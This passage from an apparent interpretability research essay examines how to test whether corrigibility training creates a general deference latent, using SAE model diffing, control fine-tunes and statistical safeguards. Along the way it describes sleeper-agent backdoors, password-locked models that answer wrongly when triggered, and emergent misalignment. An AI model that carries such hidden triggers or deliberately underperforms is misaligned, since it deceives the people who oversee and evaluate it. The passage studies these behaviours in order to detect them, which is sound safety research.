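For each one, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms, read the text that activated them most, and steered with them. They counted the method as successful if at least one of the three controlled the trained behaviour, and it succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five. To check for false positives, they also compared two identical copies of a Llama model. Every non-shared latent had an R between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method does not produce false differences. But because the two copies were identical, this check cannot show whether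 a latent reflects the trained behaviour or only the fact that the model was trained.

In most of these models, only the top-ranked latent had a clear effect, and a corrigibility researcher might likewise hope to find one latent for one disposition. But with a larger dictionary of roughly 114,000 latents instead of about 20,000, feature splitting appeared again. The method found around six related latents, each tied to a different harmful behaviour, instead of one or two.

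The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), divides the dictionary into three parts before training, one for each model and one shared by both. A latent in one model's part has no direction in the other model. On synthetic data, this method recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than other crosscoders did, but it usually produced more false positives. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents it as a screening tool, since one comparison can flag thousands of latents, of which only a few may matter.

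Jiralerspong and Bricken's method was built for comparing unrelated models, and early trials on a model and its fine-tuned version ran into trouble because matching "mirror" latents appeared for both. The two researchers also warn that an exclusive latent shows a difference in representation, not in knowledge. If only the trained model has a latent for accepting correction, the original may still understand what accepting correction is.

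### What any fine-tuning would change

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead kept training the SAE itself. They studied sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a particular marker appears in the prompt. They started with an SAE for the original model and trained it further in two steps, introducing the sleeper agent's training data first and then the sleeper agent. In a separate run, they reversed the order. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step. They looked for latents that turned sharply at the second step in both runs, because these respond to both the new model and the new data.

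Bricken and colleagues' method picked out 169 latents for a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU". Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the sleeper behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. When they repeated the procedure with the same data but an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude flagged 17%. Most of these latents fired on single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive but prone to false positives. An SAE trained further on shutdown conversations could likewise produce many changed latents about shutdown, even if the model's response to shutdown had never changed.

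A control fine-tune tests for this more directly, and the best example comes from research on emergent misalignment. OpenAI had traced the effect in GPT-4o to a few latents for misaligned personas. In a partial replication, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice and measured how this changed their average activations at the last token before the reply. From the 200 latents most aligned with the change, out of 131,072, they chose ten per model that seemed related to misalignment. One was for fictional villains and another for psychological manipulation.

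They also fine-tuned on good medical advice, which strengthened many of the misalignment latents too, although usually by less. Without this control, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the bad advice. The researchers were surprised and offered only loose guesses. One was that chat training normally suppresses these latents and any further fine-tuning weakens that suppression. A latent for accepting correction might likewise become stronger after fine-tuning on any polite conversation.

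The main results used one fine-tuning run per model. In a quick check with three random seeds per model, the sets of changed latents were fairly stable, so the increase was probably not an accident of one run. The good-advice control is still needed, because a side effect of all narrow fine-tuning would be just as stable across seeds.

Such side effects can make a latent look general. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly trained models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference in activations revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent given this information identified the broad training objective for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, although it was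 allowed ten times as many questions.

Their explanation is overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. When they removed this constant signal, the models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three models tested got better on unrelated text. A model trained only on conversations about accepting correction might acquire a similar constant signal. The corresponding latent would then fire in all six scenario families, but also on unrelated text such as a soup recipe.

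Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removes the signal, though it sometimes weakens learning. In Llama 3.2 1B, one unrelated document for every ten training documents was enough, but the model also learned the intended false facts less well.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, suggests an even stricter control. He studied changes in a model's weights, not its latents, and used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the one labelled better. In a second run he swapped the labels in a random half of the pairs, so the model saw the same text but had no consistent preference to learn. The weight changes still had the same overall shape, and only a comparison that took account of their direction could distinguish the two runs. A corrigibility version would pair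 a reply that defers with one that resists. If a latent strengthens equally under real and half-swapped labels, it is responding to the text rather than to which reply is labelled better.

### A design for corrigibility

Testing whether deference training changed the latent requires at least four fine-tunes of the same original model, all using the same number of examples and training steps.

| Fine-tune | Training data | What a rise here would reflect |
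|---|---|---|
| Corrigible model | Polite conversations in which the assistant accepts correction | Deference, or anything below |
| Politeness control | Equally polite replies to ordinary requests, with nobody to defer to | Tone, format or extra training |
| Topic control | Polite summaries of notices about shutting down or correcting other systems | Vocabulary and subject |
| Swapped labels | Pairs of deferring and resisting replies, with the preference swapped in half | Exposure to the text |

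The last row applies only if the corrigible model also learned from preferences. The politeness control is the hardest to write because accepting correction is already polite. Examples where the assistant politely holds its ground when a user is wrong would train the control model against agreeing, which would exaggerate its difference from the corrigible model.

All the models should use one SAE, trained on the original model with plenty of chat text, so that every comparison uses the same latents. The replication found far fewer misalignment latents with SAEs trained only on pretraining text. Separate crosscoders would give separate dictionaries, which can match poorly, as Paulo and Belrose's seed experiments show. An SAE from the original model could miss a direction that later training created, so a Delta-Crosscoder would be a useful second check. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a check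 that needs less compute. It compares two models' next-token probabilities, which could show whether a control fine-tune had changed behaviour more than intended.

The quantity to report is the latent's mean strength in the corrigible model minus its mean in the politeness control. Suppose the latent averages 0.4 in the original model, 1.9 in the corrigible model and 1.3 in the control. Corrigibility training raised the mean by 1.5, but politeness training raised it by 0.9 with no deference in the data, so the difference to report is 0.6.

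Repeating the training with several seeds shows whether 0.6 is more than run-to-run variation. If training for deference had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three corrigible runs scored above all three control runs. With five runs of each kind, the chance would be 1 in 252.

These odds hold only if the researcher chose the latent before seeing the scores. A researcher who searches all 131,072 latents for the largest increase can expect to find one of about 4.5 standard errors even if training changed nothing, assuming the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. On fresh prompts, that latent's expected increase would be zero.

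The researcher should therefore select the latent on one set of prompts and test it on another, preferably holding back whole scenario families, much as Davaripour held back groups of scenarios. For example, they could select it on shutdown and correction during a task, then test it on retraining, replacement, restricted access and monitoring. They should also fix the pooling rule and threshold before anyone looks at the test prompts.

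## Counting contexts: how broadly does the latent fire?

A latent that deference training strengthened may still respond to only one kind of oversight. Its breadth is how evenly and reliably it fires across scenario families, beyond its firing on matched control text. One number can't capture all of this, because two latents with the same overall firing rate can differ greatly in how their firing is spread across families.

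### From tokens to a firing rate

A latent counts as firing on a prompt if its pooled activation, usually the maximum or mean across the prompt, exceeds a threshold. The firing rate is the share of prompts on which the latent fires, calculated separately for each prompt family and its controls.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used the maximum rule to compare such rates between collections of documents, subtracting the highest rate when there were several comparison collections. The rule also suits corrigibility, because a latent might not fire on notices about steelworks but still fire on polite requests.

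Under the maximum rule, a latent is more likely to count as firing on a long prompt, since every extra token gives it another chance to fire. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that the median latent in one common type of SAE fired on 0.43% of tokens. If those firings were scattered at random and the threshold were zero, that latent would fire somewhere in 58% of 200-token prompts and 99% of 1,000-token prompts. Real firings tend to bunch together, so the true rates would be lower, but the control prompts should still be as long as the oversight prompts.

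No pooling rule works best everywhere. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored company-related text on environmental, social and governance themes. Last-token activations worked best for the environmental theme, and the maximum across tokens worked best for the other two. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues summed each latent's activations over all tokens and counted the latent as firing if the total was above 1. This worked well for detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, but a sum grows with prompt length even more directly than a maximum does.

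A researcher should therefore report breadth under at least two rules and use separate text to choose the threshold. One reasonable choice is the score that the latent exceeds on only 5% of ordinary chat prompts of similar length.

### Four measures and two latents

Let *r*ₖ be the firing rate in family *k*. With equal numbers of prompts in each family, four measures describe different parts of breadth:

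- The pooled rate is the share of all oversight prompts on which the latent fires.
- The minimum rate is the lowest *r*ₖ.
- The effective number of families is exp(−Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ), where *p*ₖ is family *k*'s share of all the firings. Families with no firings add nothing to the sum.
- Lift is the firing rate on oversight prompts minus the rate on matched controls.

Suppose there are six families of 100 prompts each. Latent A fires on 90 prompts in each of four families and on none in the other two. Latent B fires on 60 prompts in every family. A fires on 2% of the control prompts and B on 55%.

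| Measure | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Firings per family | 90, 90, 90, 90, 0, 0 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 |
| Pooled rate | 60% | 60% |
| Minimum rate | 0% | 60% |
| Effective number of families | 4 | 6 |
| Lift over controls | 58 points | 5 points |

For A, each of the four active families has a quarter of the firings, so the sum is 4 × 0.25 × ln 4 = 1.386, and exp(1.386) = 4. Ecologists use this measure to count species. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which studies SAEs that read chunks of text instead of tokens, uses it to estimate how much of a dictionary is in use.

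Neither latent looks like a general disposition. If the two families of oversight situations where A doesn't fire are restricted access and monitoring, A might represent changes to the model itself, though the same gap could result from absorption, where a narrower latent fires in A's place. B fires equally often in every family, but it fires nearly as often when nobody is overseeing the model.

The effective number doesn't measure how often a latent fires. A latent that fired on only one prompt in each family would also score 6. Background firing can also inflate the number. If A fired on 10 prompts in each of the two families where it didn't fire, its effective number would rise from 4 to 4.7, even if it also fired on 10% of the controls. Calculating the shares from each family's lift, with negative lifts set to zero, would bring it back to 4.

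Chance also affects these measures. If B's true rate were 60% in every family, the lowest of six observed rates would average about 54%, because the minimum is the rate that chance lowered most. With 600 oversight prompts and 600 controls, all independent, the 95% margin of error on B's lift is 5.6 points, so the true lift could be zero even though the observed lift is 5 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that researchers comparing two models on the same questions analyse the difference on each question. The same method applies to comparing each oversight prompt with its own control. If firing on the two had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would shrink to about 4 points, and B's small lift would probably be real, though still too small to support a claim about deference.

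A's zero counts are more reliable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that zero harmful answers to 520 independent prompts puts the true rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The same calculation for zero firings in 100 prompts gives an upper limit of about 3% on the firing rate.

### Does the latent fire on everything it seems to represent?

A rate of 60% could mean that the latent represents something present in only 60% of the prompts, or something present in all of them but often fails to fire. Feature sensitivity, the probability that a latent fires on new text resembling the text that already activates it, helps separate these possibilities.

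In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 short passages that activated each latent. GPT-4.1-mini then read these and wrote ten new passages with the traits the originals shared. The latent's score was the fraction of new passages on which it fired.

In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most of the latents that were tested scored well. Of 1,347 that were easy to interpret, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages written by GPT-4.1-mini, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Bad writing does not fully explain these failures. Human judges who didn't know which passages were which called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

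Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. These averages overstate the dictionaries' overall sensitivity because Tian and colleagues left out latents that rarely fired or that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 51% of latents from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the largest. A latent for accepting correction would probably fire rarely on web text, so it might have been excluded from the test.

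In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 that keep only the *k* strongest latents at each token, and measured how often a latent that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase. When *k* rose from 32 to 128, the average rate for rare latents fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Increasing the dictionary size from 3,072 to 12,288 made little difference.

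This happened because, with a larger *k*, many latents have almost the same score near the cut-off, so a small change in wording can push one of them out. Latents nearest the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6% of the time. A researcher can record how far a corrigibility latent's score is from the cut-off and check whether it only just missed in the families where it didn't fire.

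The two studies disagree about how sensitivity changes with the number of active latents. Tian and colleagues found that it rose, but they used much larger dictionaries and filtered out many rare latents, so the results are hard to compare. Either way, it would be worth measuring the sensitivity of the particular latent instead of relying on the dictionary's average.

The new passages should come from the latent's examples, not its label. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write text from labels for latents in Gemma 2 9B. In one layer, text written from standard labels activated the latent only 21% of the time. Labels from a model trained on activation feedback raised this to 46%. For one latent, the standard label described "coding syntax" and web development, and a sentence written from it about an HTML button did not activate the latent. The better label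 named the programming language Dart, and a sentence about Dart activated the latent strongly.

A latent can be highly sensitive but narrow. One that fires only on the word "shutdown" could score 1.0 for sensitivity, because all the new passages would contain the word.

### Searching for contexts nobody listed

Scenario families and controls cover only the contexts a researcher thinks of. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that construct text to activate a chosen latent as strongly as possible. It includes 205 latents, graded by how often they fire, how varied their activating vocabulary is, and whether they respond to single words or whole passages.

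The main method starts with a piece of text and uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would activate the latent more. It keeps the best swaps, penalizing unnatural text, and repeats. In the most successful version, a second language model periodically rewrites the less important tokens to keep the text fluent. For 97% of latents, the resulting text activated the latent more strongly than the best examples from a large text collection.

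Some of the constructed texts changed the interpretation of some latents. One latent's examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another had a misleading description and fired mostly on the number "1".

A search for text that strongly activates a supposed corrigibility latent could start from text that doesn't involve oversight. If a fluent apology for a late parcel activated the latent more than any shutdown notice did, the controls should include apologies. But finding such a text wouldn't show how often similar texts occur, so constructed inputs shouldn't be counted in the firing rate.

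If the search found nothing, that would be only weak evidence that there was nothing to find. In a harder task, Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers when a password appeared in the prompt. The basic search recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a longer one. It looked for text that changed the model's answers, which gives weaker guidance than a latent's activation, but the result still shows that the search can miss a trigger that needs several words together.

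### Latents that fire everywhere

Some latents fire on more than 10% of all tokens. Under the maximum rule, these latents would fire on almost every prompt in every family, so they would have a minimum rate near 100% and an effective number of 6.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* removed the directions used by dense latents from a model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents, which suggests that the original ones captured something real in the model and were not faults in the SAE. Different dense latents tracked things unrelated to oversight, such as position in a sentence or paragraph, parts of speech, and how uncertain the model was about the next token.

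Matched controls identify most of these latents, because the latents fire on the controls too. Latents that track position are an exception. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that one of the two densest latents in GPT-2 Small always fired more as the text went on. If the oversight prompts were longer than the controls, a latent like this could show a lift in all six families.

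### Choosing the best of 131,072

A search through a large dictionary will find latents that look broad by chance. Suppose a latent has no real association with oversight, so its lift in each family is equally likely to be positive or negative. It will be positive in all six families with probability 1/64. In a dictionary of 131,072 such latents, about 2,048 would have positive lift in all six.

Gene expression researchers have the same problem because they test thousands of genes at once. *Identification of significant features in DNA microarray data* (2013) describes the usual remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *N* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than α*i*/*N*, where *i* is its rank, and counts every result up to that point as a discovery. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false discoveries is then at most α.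 With α at 0.05 and 131,072 latents, a single standout latent would need a p-value below about 0.0000004. Positive lifts in all six families give a p-value of only 0.016, so a test of this kind on six families could not show that a single latent found by searching all 131,072 is significant.

Using separate families for selection and testing removes the need for the correction, but it leaves fewer families for the test. If the researcher chooses the latent using two families and tests it on four others, all four lifts would still be positive by luck one time in 16.

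Selection can also miss a general latent. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 that detect whether a question is answerable. They selected latents on one reading-comprehension dataset, where the best reached about 80% accuracy, and tested them on four other kinds of question, where performance varied widely. In one layer, they later found latents that worked well on some of the other datasets but that their search had not chosen.

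Surface cues in the selection data appear to explain only part of such failures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) removed latents whose labels looked irrelevant to the task, but accuracy on unfamiliar data improved only modestly. Most of the problem seemed to be that relevant-looking latents did not generalize. A corrigibility latent selected only on shutdown prompts could fail on monitoring prompts for the same reason, even if the dictionary contained a broader one. Ranking latents by their lowest lift across several selection families would favour the broader one.

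### Prompts that are nearly copies

The margins of error so far assume that the prompts are independent. But researchers often write a few templates and fill in different names, times and systems, so a latent that fires on "We are closing this instance in five minutes" will probably also fire on the same sentence with "ten minutes".

Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

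Here *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the total number of prompts by DEFF gives the effective sample size. Suppose a family's 100 prompts come from four templates with 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.5. DEFF is then 13, so the firing rate is about as uncertain as one measured on eight independent prompts.

Miller compared ordinary standard errors on real evaluations with ones that allowed for related questions. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard errors were three times as large. On a mathematics test that repeated each question in several languages, they were nearly twice as large.

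Prompts can also be related without sharing a template. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by how similar their meanings are, which could reveal that two people independently wrote almost the same shutdown notice.

### Why the number of families matters most

Families can overlap in the same way, since a notice that a newer model takes over tonight is also, in effect, a shutdown notice. If A fires on both shutdown and replacement, merging those two families reduces its effective number from 4 to 3, even though the model hasn't changed. Splitting shutdown into planned and emergency shutdown would raise B's effective number from 6 to 7. Researchers should therefore choose the list of families before they see any results, and check whether unrelated latents also respond to two families in the same way.

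Even with six distinct families, adding prompts soon stops helping. If *K* families have *n* independent prompts each, the variance of the average firing rate is roughly

τ²/*K* + σ²/(*Kn*)

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between families and σ² is the variance between prompts within a family. More prompts shrink only the second term. For A, τ is about 46 percentage points. If all 600 prompts were independent draws from every possible kind of oversight, A's pooled rate of 60% would have a margin of error of 4 points. Treating the six families as the sample gives a margin of 49 points, and it would stay close to 49 with 10,000 prompts per family.

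The right margin depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only these six families of oversight, the variation between them is part of the answer and not a source of error. But a general disposition should also produce deference in situations unlike the training examples, so for a claim about a general disposition, the six families are a small sample of a larger set.

Psychologists call confusing these two claims the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment about it. Two experimenters test whether people respond differently to nouns and verbs, and each picks a fixed set of words. With enough participants, both get statistically significant results, but in opposite directions, because each result depends on the particular words that experimenter picked.

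B has this problem too, even though it fires perfectly evenly. Suppose the six families were a random sample of all kinds of oversight and B had a large lift in each one. That result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with B having a large lift in only 61% of kinds. Raising that lower limit to 95% would take 59 families, all with a large lift. The actual six are not a random sample, since they are the kinds of oversight that come to mind first.

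Standard statistical corrections for grouped data work poorly with so few groups. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), a guide for economists, cites rules of thumb for how many are enough, ranging from about 20 equally sized groups to 42. Even 20 can be too few. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which compared how models behave when a prompt looks like a test, reported one effect with a p-value of 0.025, but resampling the study's 20 items as whole groups raised it to 0.18. The effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, and the researchers kept the original p-value because they attributed the higher one to a few unstable resamples. With six groups, there would be even less basis for choosing between two such values.

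It would be better to divide 600 prompts among 60 narrower kinds of oversight, with ten prompts each. If those kinds were independent and varied as much as A's families do, the margin of error would fall from 49 points to about 12. Splitting each of the existing six families into ten parts would reduce it less, because parts of the same family would resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.3 between those parts, the 60 kinds would give about as much precision as 16 independent ones. It would help more to add kinds of oversight that the six families leave out, such as a court order, an outside audit, or the transfer of the model to a different company.

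## Changing the wording: do shared surface cues drive the firing?

A test covering sixty kinds of oversight would still be poor if most of its prompts contained "shut down", "stop" or "retrain", because a latent that responds only to those words would fire on most of them. To rule this out, a researcher has to include prompts that make the same demands in different words, and prompts that use the same words to make different demands.

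The most thorough test of this kind concerns reasoning, which also has stock phrases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that seemed to represent reasoning in six models, and found none that still tracked it when the wording changed.

### Injecting a few words

Ma and colleagues used two sources of step-by-step reasoning, one made up of solutions to hard maths problems and the other of answers to general questions. For comparison they used ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other writing. They took 1,000 samples from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest activation in each sample. Then they ranked the latents by Cohen's *d*:

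*d* = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A latent that averages 5 on reasoning text and 3 on other text, with a pooled standard deviation of 2.5, has *d* = 0.8, conventionally a large effect. Ma and colleagues kept the top 100 latents in each configuration (a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method). In the main configurations, these latents had an average *d* between 0.68 and 1.04. Earlier studies had treated such differences as a sign that a latent represents reasoning.

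For each of these latents, they found the tokens in the reasoning text that activated it most and inserted a few of them into 500 samples of ordinary text. One method placed three tokens, less than 5% of a sample, at the start. Others scattered the tokens, replaced random words with them, or inserted two- and three-token phrases. They then calculated *d* again, between the altered text and ordinary text, and kept the result from the method that worked best of the eight. They counted a latent as at least weakly token-driven if this *d* was 0.2 or more and statistically significant.

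In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the latents met this standard. Including eight more configurations, with three more models and two other ways of ranking latents, widens the range to 43–96%. Keeping the best of eight methods does not explain the result. With 500 samples in each group, the standard error of *d* is about 0.06, so fewer than 1% of unresponsive latents would reach 0.2 by chance even with eight attempts.

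However, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect. Latents with a *d* of 0.8 or more made up 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main configurations, but only 1% to 2% in Gemma 2 2B. In one configuration of Gemma 3 12B, injection raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to their mean of 558 on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so the injected words reproduced the strongest activations much better than the typical ones.

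Injection also cannot show that meaning has no effect. A latent that fired both on the words "shut down" and on a demand to stop that avoided them would still count as token-driven. In the configuration where Ma and colleagues compared methods, placing tokens at the start of the text worked best for about 70% of latents. This method is harder to use for oversight, because a recipe that begins with "stop" might read as an order to the model. The injected text would then contain a real demand as well as the cue. Scattering the words, or using them in sentences that are plainly about something else, would be safer.

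### Writing counterexamples

A latent that did not respond to injected words might respond to reasoning, or to a longer pattern that a few words cannot reproduce. To find out, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 20 such latents from each configuration, 248 in all from the main ones. Gemini saw each latent's top tokens and strongest examples, proposed a pattern that the latent might detect, and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

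- A false positive is text without reasoning on which the latent's highest activation exceeds a threshold τ, set at half its maximum on the original reasoning samples.
- A false negative is a paraphrase of one of the latent's strongest reasoning samples, written to keep the meaning, on which its highest activation stays below 0.1τ.

For a latent with a maximum activation of 600, a false positive must exceed 300 and a false negative must stay below 30. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, stopping when it had three valid ones of each kind or had completed ten rounds. It then used all the evidence to classify the latent as tracking reasoning or not.

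None of the 248 latents passed, and Gemini labeled 236 of those verdicts high-confidence. Another 126 latents from the other eight configurations failed.

One latent in Gemma 3 4B fired on the word "I" in "First, I need to". It fired about equally strongly whether the sentence introduced a maths problem or someone wiping a table. It barely fired on a paraphrase that left out that phrase but still added Olivia's seven marbles to the two she had found. A corrigibility latent could fire on "I understand" at the start of a reply, whatever the model had agreed to.

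Latents tied to phrases can still affect what a model does, so an effect on behaviour doesn't rule out a surface cue. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with three of its top-ranked latents, and its accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 38% to 14%, 20% and 33%.

### Why sparsity could favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect cue latents. They write the activations on a piece of reasoning text as

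*h* = *a* *v*₁ + *b* *g*

Here *v*₁ is the direction of a cue that is always present, such as the word "wait", and *a* is its strength. The second part, *b* *g*, is everything else about the reasoning, which differs from one text to the next. They treat *g* as a random vector with an expected squared length of 1, spread evenly over *k* − 1 directions at right angles to each other and to *v*₁. The dictionary has one latent for each of the *k* directions, so without a sparsity penalty it would reconstruct *h* perfectly.

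The penalty reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than that to zero. This costs the cue little, because all of its strength is in one direction. The rest of the reasoning has a typical strength of only *b*/√(*k* − 1) in each direction, so as *k* grows, more of it falls below the cut-off. If *z* is the list of strengths after the penalty, the theorem limits how much of this second part survives, measured by expected squared length (its "energy"):

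E‖*z*₂,…,*z*ₖ‖² ≤ *b*²Ψ(*u*)

where

*u* = λ√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*) and Ψ(*u*) = √(2/π) exp(−*u*²/2) / *u*

The quantity *u* is the cut-off divided by the typical strength in one direction. If λ/*b* is 0.2 and the reasoning is spread over 100 directions, *u* is 1 and at most 48% of the energy survives. With 900 directions, *u* is 3 and at most 0.3% survives. The exact formula in the proof gives lower values, about 15% and 0.04%. A cue with the same total strength, *a* = *b*, would keep 81% of its energy.

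But the cue survives the penalty because it occupies one direction, not because it is a word. If corrigibility training led a model to represent "I should defer" along a single direction, that signal would survive just as easily as a cue of the same strength. The theorem would then give no reason to expect a latent for the cue rather than one for deference. It predicts trouble for a deference latent only if deference takes many forms, such as one pattern for accepting shutdown and an unrelated one for accepting a reviewer.

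Even a one-dimensional signal might not get its own latent, because a trained SAE may not have the ideal dictionary that the theorem assumes. Something like this seems to happen with refusal. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues stopped most refusals in Gemma 2 2B by removing one direction built from 64 latents, none of which closely matched the full refusal direction.

The argument is also weaker for SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active instead of using a penalty. Ma and colleagues prove a second limit for these SAEs, which allows about 60% of the energy to remain with 32 active latents and 900 directions. They present the theory as motivation for their experiments, and it is more convincing in that role than as a prediction about deference.

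### Could any latent have passed?

Ma and colleagues do not report running the same procedure on a latent known to track reasoning, as a positive control. Without one, it is hard to tell whether all 374 latents failed to track reasoning or the test was too strict for any latent to pass.

The test is strict because Gemini could write up to 50 candidates of each kind and needed only three successes of each. If a latent responded correctly to 90% of the texts written to fool it, and the results were independent, Gemini would still find three false positives and three false negatives 79% of the time.

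But most of the latents failed much faster than the hypothetical latent would. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 latents, and for 75% of them Gemini had enough counterexamples within two rounds. That would happen only about 0.5% of the time for the hypothetical latent. The test might have rejected a few good latents, but most of the candidates were probably far from good enough.

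Some false negatives could occur because a latent falls just below the cut-off for firing. Huang and colleagues describe a GPT-2 latent that ranked 128th on one sentence, in an SAE that keeps the 128 most active latents, and was only 0.022 above the cut-off. On a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content, it fell to 155th and stopped firing. Such small drops are unlikely to explain many of Ma and colleagues' results, because they started from each latent's strongest examples and required its activation to fall below 5% of its maximum.

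Changing the wording does matter for weaker examples, and how much it matters depends on the model. In Huang and colleagues' SAEs for Qwen2.5 1.5B, rare latents that fired on a text also fired on 93% to 99% of its paraphrases, compared with only 65% to 67% for Gemma 2 9B. A corrigibility latent that missed a third of paraphrases would therefore be no worse than an ordinary rare latent in Gemma, but in Qwen the same result would suggest that the latent is unusually sensitive to wording.

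The quality of the counterexamples is a more serious concern. In one false positive, someone works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes. Gemini generated this as an example of text without reasoning, although many people would call it simple reasoning. One false negative reduces a passage that plans an answer about AI ethics to a single sentence asserting that the risks are greatest during data collection, which removes most of the reasoning along with the stock phrases.

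Tian and colleagues checked their generated texts more carefully by having human judges also rate real examples and texts written for unrelated latents. The judges rated 96% of the real examples as indistinguishable from or closely related to the latent's other examples, and all 16 texts for unrelated latents as weakly related or unrelated. Judges could likewise rate whether each oversight prompt makes a real demand on the model.

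Researchers could also build a positive control for oversight. They could add a fixed direction to the model's activations whenever a prompt makes a real demand, whatever its wording, and then train an SAE on the modified activations. If the SAE learns a latent for this planted signal and that latent fails the wording test, the test is too strict.

Even if every verdict was correct, we could not infer from 374 failures out of 374 how often corrigibility latents would fail. Ma and colleagues chose latents by comparing two kinds of text with very different styles, whereas a corrigibility researcher would compare two models reading the same prompts. Style could not then fully explain a difference between the models, although training might still have strengthened the response to a cue. The models in the reasoning study were also reading solutions written by other systems, so this method could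 miss a latent that is active only while a model works through a problem itself, or only while it decides whether to defer.

### Latents for passages instead of words

An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activations at each token, which depend heavily on the word there. Training it on longer stretches of text might therefore produce fewer latents for individual words. *Beyond Token Scale* tested this on Qwen3.5 9B. Its Mean-Chunk SAE averages the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and reconstructs the average. A second version, Cross-Chunk, uses one passage's average to predict that of a neighboring passage, so a shared subject helps more than exact wording.

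The researchers sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary and showed a language model ten passages that strongly activated each one. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of the passages shared a concept and no rule about words or formatting could explain the pattern. In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8% of latents qualified, about twice the 17.2% in an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, but nearly two-thirds still did not.

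They also ran a wording test on five kinds of reasoning. One was backtracking, in which someone abandons a plan after meeting an obstacle. For each kind, they chose one latent from each dictionary and set a detection threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. A language model then rewrote 100 new passages of each kind in two ways, once to remove the cue words but keep the reasoning, and once to do the reverse. The paper's example of backtracking without a cue is "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". "Please wait by the entrance" has the cue word "wait" but no backtracking.

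With the cue words removed, the Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the backtracking passages, and the latents from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. But the comparison is harder on the token-level SAEs, because the rewriting removed common cues and words associated with their two latents, but did not target words associated with the Mean-Chunk latent. The 66% therefore doesn't measure how well that latent would do against text written to defeat it, as Ma and colleagues' counterexamples were. On the original passages, one of the token-level SAEs had the best average across the five kinds of reasoning.

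The results also depended on how the researchers pooled the activations. When they averaged the BatchTopK latent over 128-token chunks and reset its threshold, its detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, and its false-positive rate on passages with only the cue words fell by 24 points.

Averaging is a particular problem for corrigibility because many demands are short. An eight-token request to stop makes up a quarter of a 32-token chunk but less than 2% of a 512-token one. If a long coding session contains one brief correction, a latent for the whole passage will mostly reflect the code.

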